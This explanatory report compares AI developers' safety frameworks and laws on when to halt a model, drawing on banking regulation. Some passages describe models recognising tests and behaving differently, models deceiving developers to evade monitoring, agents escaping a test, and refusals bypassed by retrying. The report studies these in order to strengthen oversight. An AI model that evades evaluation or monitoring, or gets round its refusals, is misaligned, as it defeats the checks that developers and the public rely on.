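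The policy's firmest deadlines are for reports. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30-day deadline matters because a company can rely on a model without releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

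### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

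OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk threshold also needs a probability, and OpenAI does not say what probability of severe harm would count as sufficiently small. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to release it.

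AI can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by cutting the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. A developer whose rate of progress had tripled could be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of this one. Requiring a sustained speedup also delays detection. If OpenAI took three months to confirm a fivefold speedup, it would by then have made as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate would have produced. OpenAI partly avoids this problem with a second test, under which a single AI agent that outperforms human research scientists counts as Critical.

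| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A model, or the pace of AI progress, reaches one of four thresholds | A model reaches High or Critical in one of three areas |
| Measurement | Anthropic's own evaluations and arguments, with no fixed set of tests | Evaluations that OpenAI develops or adopts |
| Required action | Explain the risk publicly; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | High: add safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
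| Models already released | Risk reports cover them, but no threshold requires withdrawal | The High and Critical rules concern development and release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and an independent trust | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
| Deadline | Reports every three to six months, or within 30 days for a riskier internal model | None for the halt |

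### Google DeepMind's policy

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. The company checks for these capabilities throughout a model's life and plans its safeguards in advance, according to its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. These checks could reveal a danger after release, but they lead to a halt only if someone is required to act on the results.

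The April 2026 version raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, to better protect those models against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers this an improvement but finds the new governance section thin. In its view, the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

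### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its Critical rule in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing, and was pausing some work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By the end of September OpenAI had released a model with a Critical rating.

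OpenAI acted when it suspected a Critical capability, earlier than a strict reading of its rule required. That is good practice, for the same reason that the bank sets its trigger below its harm limit. But the condition for resuming was weak, because OpenAI both wrote the standard for Critical safeguards and decided whether Astra's safeguards met it. A bank's supervisors would probably object if the bank could restart a faulty agent on those terms.

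The monitoring in the new safeguards added about 20% to the computing required, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. As the title suggests, OpenAI had also begun to rewrite the framework itself.

In November OpenAI published a rule that looks much more like one of the bank's triggers. It trains models in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In research jobs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The automatic stop responds to an event that anyone can recognise, so nobody has to judge how capable the model is. However, both measures apply to models in training and research, not to products that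 customers use.

### An outside assessment of the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions, and they draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, since a developer that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

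The benchmark includes a version of the if-then commitment with two measurements, one indicating how dangerous a model is and the other how well its safeguards work. When the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the developer should pause development or deployment. For example, if a model passes a test of its ability to make pathogens, the developer might require that expert testers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, and keep the model off the market until the safeguards meet that standard.

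Few developers had written anything that precise. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or who could veto it. They also tended to promise future safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. An outsider could not tell from such a policy when the company would stop, or afterwards whether it should have stopped.

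Stelling and colleagues took their benchmark from an earlier paper that shares authors with theirs, and another team might weight the criteria differently. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score is for an older version.

Developers have good reason not to set every test and safeguard years ahead. Anthropic found that specific testing methods could become outdated as research advanced, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. But this does not justify leaving open who can stop a model, how quickly they must decide and what happens to customers in the meantime, because none of that depends on which test turns out to be best.

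A developer could write a useful trigger for a released model today. For example, suppose testers find a method that reliably gets the model to give dangerous help with biology. If engineers cannot block the method within 24 hours, the developer could restrict answers about laboratory work to approved users. If the method still works a day later, the developer could suspend the model. These times are illustrative, but a developer could test whether it can meet them.

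### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats high-risk systems, which have certain listed uses, separately from general-purpose models. Shelby's lender would have a high-risk system if it operated in the EU, because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Handling card disputes is probably not on the list, so most of the following duties would not apply to the card-dispute agent.

Article 14 of the Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to build in a way to halt it in a safe state, such as a "stop" button, but does not require anyone to use it.

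Article 20 requires a supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. This is the clearest halt trigger in the Act, and it applies to systems already running. But the lender's managers may still disagree about whether 3% wrong approvals is a "reason to think" so. The lender could use its own numerical trigger to decide when it considers the condition met.

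None of these duties binds the lender yet. The Act originally applied them to systems like the lender's from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules is 2 August 2028.

The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding.

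Article 93 gives the Commission the power to halt a model, but no level of harm or capability obliges it to do so. A recall could also do little about an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded it can keep using it.

### The EU code of practice

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law.

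The code comes closest to combining the two kinds of threshold. A signatory must define levels of risk in advance, using measurable model capabilities, and decide which levels are acceptable. If the risk from its model is unacceptable, or soon will be, it must reduce the risk before it continues. Where necessary, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or keep it off the market. Unlike the High and Critical rules in OpenAI's framework, these requirements clearly cover models already in use.

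The developer still chooses the levels, so a careless company could set them too high. But it must submit its framework to the EU's AI Office, where officials can compare it with others. This may make the weakest frameworks easier to challenge.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the law does not require it to stop the model.

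SB 53 gives some legal force to a promise to halt. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine would cost the smallest of them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law may also discourage clear promises, because it is easier to tell that a company has broken a commitment to halt at a stated number than a statement that it "may consider" halting.

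The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers.

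| Law or code | When it applies | Halt or report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems | Neither; the system must have a way to stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The same | The supplier must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The same | The deployer must suspend a dangerous system and report it |
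| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Since 2 August 2026 | The Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU code of practice | Already applies to developers that sign | Signatories must not continue at a risk they have defined as unacceptable |
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Report |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Report |

A federal law could change the rules in both states, and Congress has debated whether such a law should prevent states from making their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting any federal bill to mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

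### A compulsory wait

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and access for outside evaluators similar to what employees have. It would also limit how fast developers can use AI to improve AI and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

Under the speed limit, a developer that finishes training a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it for research on better models. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, as an experiment, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate.

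A wait like this has an advantage over a capability threshold because the developer does not need to prove the model dangerous before it applies. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier, but that is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But a fixed wait, like the 15-minute halts in share trading, can end before anyone has solved the problem. It would protect people better if evaluators used the time to test the model and could extend the wait when they found something wrong.

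Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei describes the company's measures as voluntary, so Anthropic can decide when to end them.

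## Where does the method fail for open-ended capabilities?

A developer that promises to halt at a capability threshold has to know what its model can do. A bank can check whether its card-dispute agent does its one task correctly, but a general-purpose model's capabilities are open-ended, so nobody can fully list or test them before people use the model.

The financial method relies on five assumptions that hold well enough for payments or insurance claims: a firm can identify a service and its users, past incidents are a guide to what to prepare for, a system behaves in use as it does in a test, harm grows with time, and the firm can restore the service afterwards. When these assumptions fail for a general-purpose model, the method can be adapted to work without some of them but not others.

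### People who never used the model

The PRA expects firms to know who uses an important business service, but the developer of a general-purpose model often can't know this. One customer might use the model to summarise contracts, while a hospital might use it to sort referrals, having bought access through a supplier the developer has never heard of. The method is harder to apply here but still usable, because the hospital can set a tolerance for its own service and the developer can ask its largest customers what would fail if the model stopped working.

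People outside the service are much harder to account for. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that a Firefox user only had to visit a website for an attacker to copy files from their computer. The victims of such an attack might never have heard of GLM-5.3, and Z.ai would have no list of them.

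The pedestrian whom Cruise's taxi dragged was not a user either, but Cruise knew that its taxis would meet pedestrians and could have set a limit on injuries to them. Z.ai would have to consider everyone whom any of its model's abilities could hurt. Sidhu and colleagues add that some signs of harm appear only at cloud providers or companies that build on a model, so no single organisation sees them all. The method fails here because a firm cannot enforce a limit on harm it cannot count.

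### Scenarios without a precedent

Firms can base their scenarios on past incidents and near misses, but a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had observed. A bank that wrote its scenarios in March, using attacks from the previous five years, would have prepared for weaker attackers than it might soon face.

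The bank can adapt by using test results as well as history. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. If a new model gets much further than earlier ones, the bank can assume that real attackers will soon improve too.

However, testers can only test for an ability that someone has thought of. Before July 2026, few firms would have had a scenario in which another company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into their systems. The method therefore still partly works for abilities that testers can name, but it fails for those nobody has imagined.

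### Thirty million clean trials

Developers would have less need of precedents if they could show by testing that a model almost never fails dangerously. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

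**upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n**

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. The bank can use this bound easily, because ruling out its unacceptable rate of 6 serious errors per 100,000 cases takes about 50,000 cases without one, the number of disputes it handles in a day. To show that a failure rate is below one in ten million, a developer needs 30 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47 million in total.

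| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people now use language models so much that behaviour too rare to observe in testing will appear after release. Even after 30 million clean trials, a model with a billion uses a day could still fail up to 100 times a day. That rate might be acceptable if each failure is an insult, but not if it is a usable set of instructions for a weapon.

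If each trial takes an agent ten minutes, 10,000 agents could complete 30 million trials in three weeks. A large developer could probably afford this. But the bound applies only if the trials resemble what people will ask the model to do, which nobody knows in advance for a general-purpose model.

Better sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it fails more often, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the change. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting where they could best check their estimates, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary trials. At that rate, an estimate that takes 30 million ordinary trials would need the computing power of fewer than 40,000.

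The researchers used two small models, and even on the smaller one, their estimates for these events could be wrong by a factor of about 16. Their method could greatly reduce the effort of measuring a known danger, but they had to choose the failure and the prompt before they began, so it would not reveal dangers nobody had thought to test for.

A person who wants to misuse a model can also try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 trials. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after each step, the same record supports the 1% limit for only ten attempts. An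 agent that saves files as it works is probably closer to the second case.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, and the test does not check this.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas a database that a bank disconnects for a drill behaves as it would in a real outage. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) confirmed that 37 open models from seven families could recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model behaved as its developer intended, because the model so often said that it was being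 tested.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the situations compared. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

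A test can also make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, a model may behave well because it thinks someone is testing it, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Tests are still useful, but developers cannot assume they know how large the error is.

The bank can largely avoid this problem by auditing real decisions after its agent has made them. A developer can do the same for common errors. It can also review real requests for help with a biological weapon, but if the model has already given someone a good answer, the review comes too late. The method can therefore be adapted to frequent, minor errors, but it fails for the rare, severe ones that a developer most needs to find in a test.

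Researchers have tried to get around this by adjusting a model's internal activity. They first trained the model to behave differently when it detected a test, then adjusted it so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A deployer such as the bank usually cannot try this, because it has no access to the internals of its supplier's model.

### Abilities gained after release

A test measures what a model can do with a particular set of tools and amount of computing. After release, somebody may connect the model to a web browser, give it software that keeps notes between attempts, or let it work for longer. The model is unchanged, but it can now complete tasks it failed in the test.

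*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures a model's hacking ability by how many hours an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.3 Codex was 3.1 hours, and it rose to 10.5 hours when the model retried the tasks it had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens, or word fragments. Because the model retried only those tasks, part of the increase may come from having a second chance, though real attackers can also try again. AISI also thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it did not try to get the best performance from them.

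Further training changes the model itself. A developer can train a released model on examples of a specialised task until it does that task better. If the weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can do this.

A capability threshold therefore needs a margin. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete ten-hour hacking tasks. If better tools and more computing could triple the length of the tasks it can complete after release, the developer should add those safeguards once its own tests reach about three hours. The margin is a guess, because nobody knows which tools will exist in a year. The developer should also test again before it makes a large change, such as letting customers' agents run ten times as long. It can enforce this retesting on its own service but not on copies of the model that other people run.

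### Harm that does not grow with time

A time limit suits outages and many AI faults. Each extra hour of Grok's abusive posts or GPT-4o's flattery reached more people.

Suppose a model takes 40 seconds to give someone the missing step in making a weapon. The harm depends on what that person does over the following months, and shutting the model down an hour later will not remove what they have learned.

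The developer can count requests instead of hours. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. If people make 1,000 dangerous requests a day, and one in 50,000 gets a usable answer, the developer can expect one such answer every 50 days. Stopping the model early would reduce the chance that it gives any usable answer.

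An impact tolerance does not depend on how likely a failure is, but this adaptation requires the firm to estimate that probability, because the count of requests is useless without a failure rate. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The same paper compares a definition that includes only harmful answers with a broader one that adds any failure to refuse, and a still broader one that also adds meaningless text.

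### Weights that nobody can recall

An incident at a bank ends when the bank restores the service. The developer of a closed model can similarly withdraw the model, repair it and return it to customers, but an open-weight developer cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

AISI explains that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. Users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, though sometimes they do not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

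The method fails for models with open weights, because a halt trigger can work only before the weights are public. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had warned that the model was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. A developer could go further by first offering such a model only through its own service, where the developer can still halt it, and releasing the weights if no serious problem appears. Even then, someone may discover a dangerous use after the weights are public.

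### How much time a halt gains

If an open-weight model with similar abilities will appear within months, one developer's halt delays misuse but does not prevent it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January.

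The lag in hacking ability may be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. AISI put the gap at four to seven months for an earlier model, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. These estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap grew again in the autumn.

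The lag starts when the closed model is released, so halting later gains the developer less time. If the gap is 93 days and the developer stops its model 30 days after release, people who want to misuse it may have to wait another 63 days for an open equivalent. If the developer stops it after 100 days, they may already have one. Halting before release could gain more time, because companies may reach these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. But a rival could still release its closed model first.

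AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, which is an argument against a complete shutdown. Suppose hospitals' software suppliers need nine months to find and fix the most serious flaws in their products, and an open-weight model as capable as the closed one will arrive in six. The hospitals will be exposed for three months, or longer if the halt also prevents the suppliers from using the closed model. The developer should therefore consider blocking access for everyone except vetted defenders.

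Lambert thinks some people exaggerated the danger of open-weight models. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of greater harm. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in what some called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert still largely held this view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive period of repairs. Two months is a short time to judge by, and Lambert's argument is weaker for dangers that a software update cannot fix.

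The gap matters much less when the problem is the model's own behaviour. After xAI suspended Grok's public replies, an open-weight chatbot with similar abilities would not have restored the abusive posts. A halt is also useful against a faulty agent acting without anyone's encouragement.

### Limits for the services society needs

Defenders of the financial method can reasonably reply that firms do not need a list of everything a model can do, because the PRA tells them to ignore the cause of a disruption when they set a tolerance. A government could set limits on disruption to the services society must keep running, whatever new models turn out to be capable of. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee already has such a limit for payments. A health ministry could decide that no emergency department may be without patient records for more than 12 hours, and test this by having staff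 work on paper. The limit would apply whether an AI system, a flood or a failed software update had made the records unavailable.

This is a strong case for using the method to prepare for AI. The method works even for open-weight models, because preparing does not depend on anyone being able to stop them. But it does not help a developer decide when to halt. If attackers use a downloaded model to disable a hospital's records for 30 hours, the ministry learns that the hospital needs a better backup, but the developer has no service to switch off.

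The developer of a closed model could agree to restrict it if an attack using the model pushed two hospitals past their limits. But the developer would first have to discover that the attackers had used its model, which could take weeks.

The cause also matters when a firm tests a tolerance. If one of a city's ten hospitals loses its records, the other nine can take its patients, but no hospital can do this if all ten lose their records on the same day. The scenario the city should prepare for depends partly on what attackers can do.

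A capable model might make such a widespread failure easier to cause. The Bank of England wrote in November 2026 that AI's growing abilities, notably in agents and open-weight models, were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. Regulators would therefore have to keep revising which scenarios count as plausible, using the same uncertain evidence about models' abilities. The method works considerably less well here, but it is still useful.

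### Mass casualties

The reply is weakest for irreversible harms. Impact tolerances are meant for disruptions that people can bear until the service returns. A hospital can catch up on its paperwork after 12 hours without records, but the deaths from a biological attack are permanent. A government could hardly publish a tolerable number of deaths other than zero, so the halt would have to come before the first death, and a trigger based on counting deaths would be too late.

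Limits on the disruption of health services could still save lives. Suppose 100 people need hospital beds at the start of an outbreak, the number doubles every four days, and 6,400 beds are available. The hospitals will be full after 24 days. Doubling the beds would gain only four days, while detecting the outbreak eight days earlier would gain eight days in which to slow its spread. Both are worth preparing for, but any help from the model may have come months before patients arrive.

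Several laws define serious incidents in terms that would also trigger a halt too late. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The EU AI Act gives companies ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules may still help other companies avoid the same failure.

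California's SB 53 comes closer to a useful trigger, because it includes some events that have not yet harmed anyone. One is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could decide in advance to stop a model after such an event.

A halt trigger for mass casualties has to respond to a warning, such as a newly discovered ability, a near miss or the failure of a safeguard. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a warning that OpenAI acted on. OpenAI rates the model High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio, an outside tester, received access on 26 October 2026 and sent its preliminary findings four days later. In a test about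 evading biological screening, an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests, while versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test, and it released the model on 17 November.

A developer could turn this into a written rule not to release a model while any layer of its biological safeguards fails an outside test. After release, the same rule could require the developer to suspend the model's help with biology until testers confirm a repair. SecureBio was able to find the weakness because it knew which requests the model should refuse, but nobody can write such a test for a dangerous ability they have not yet imagined.

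## Will a company keep a commitment to halt?

A written halt trigger is useful only if the company obeys it when stopping has become expensive. Suppose a developer promises to withdraw its main model if testers find a dangerous ability that the developer cannot quickly block. The promise wins $1 billion of business from cautious customers. The developer estimates a 10% chance that it will have to stop for two months, which would cost $3 billion, so the promise has an expected cost of $300 million and looks worthwhile. If testers then find such an ability, the developer already has the customers, and the halt is certain to cost $3 billion. The developer now gains by finding a reason why the promise doesn't apply, unless breaking it would cost more than $3 billion.

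Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. A government that wants to keep the land empty announces that it will not build flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice, and builders who expect this will ignore the announcement. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by binding itself to a rule than by making the best choice at each moment.

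The case for discretion is that people who write a rule know less than the people who have to apply it. For example, Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this level of ability was not dangerous enough to need them, and changed the threshold to trigger further tests instead. That decision may well have been correct, but a company with $3 billion at stake has a reason to make the same argument even when it is wrong, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was.

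Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, though Mowshowitz would like them to honour it even then. Mowshowitz also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold when it technically has not. A sensible compromise is to let managers stop a system before the rule requires it, but make them get someone else's consent to delay a required halt.

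### Prompt corrective action

US banking law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, a system called prompt corrective action. Congress introduced it in 1991 because regulators had used their discretion badly. During the 1980s they had the power to close insolvent savings institutions but let many stay open in the hope that they would recover. Some of these institutions gambled to win back their losses, and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion.

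Capital is a bank's assets minus its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund do. The table gives the main thresholds in force during the 2008 crisis. If a bank's results fell in different categories, the worst one applied.

| Category | Capital as a share of total assets | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | None |
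| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | Regulators must go further, for example by forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure | Not used | Regulators must take over the bank within 90 days, or document why another course is better |

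Congress later ordered its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study how well the system had worked, including whether other indicators could help regulators act sooner, as CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* explains. The GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that failed after its capital triggered the procedure had caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never been through the procedure.

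The triggers came too late because capital is slow to reflect bad loans. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $50 million in capital, or 5%. Its borrowers will fail to repay $60 million, but so far it has recorded only $20 million of losses. Its reported capital is $30 million, or about 3.1% of its remaining assets, so the law requires a recovery plan even though the bank is already insolvent by $10 million.

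The GAO found that earnings, loan quality, liquidity and heavy lending to a single sector gave earlier warnings than capital did. Regulators had often, but not consistently, acted on these signs before the capital triggers applied. The GAO's options for reform were to raise the capital thresholds, adjust them for each bank's risk, or add a trigger not based on capital.

Some banks avoided failure because they raised capital to stay out of the procedure, so the comparison of losses does not prove that the rule was useless. But an obligation to act helps much less when it depends on a measure that is the last to change. The 90-day deadline is a better model for AI because it leaves room for judgement but requires regulators who want to keep a bank open to justify the delay.

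### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a promise to stop. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The policy grouped safeguards into levels, with higher levels required for more capable models. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left the later ones largely blank.

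The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it replaced tests specified in advance with a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also let improvements to a model accumulate for six months before a full assessment, up from three.

The commitment did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. It has since said it takes such precautions even when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because these safeguards came at a reasonable cost, they did not test whether Anthropic would keep a promise that seriously hurt its business.

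In February 2026, Anthropic removed the general commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- It could not tell clearly whether models had crossed some thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.
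- Governments had been slow to act, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The third reason is the strongest, because a promise to halt until a company meets an impossible standard is a promise to halt indefinitely. The first is weaker, since a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous could still promise to wait while it finds out. Anthropic also considered defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for dropping the promise openly instead.

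Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its word, and that some asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) replied that the policy had always allowed revisions and had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought the policy bound the company more tightly.

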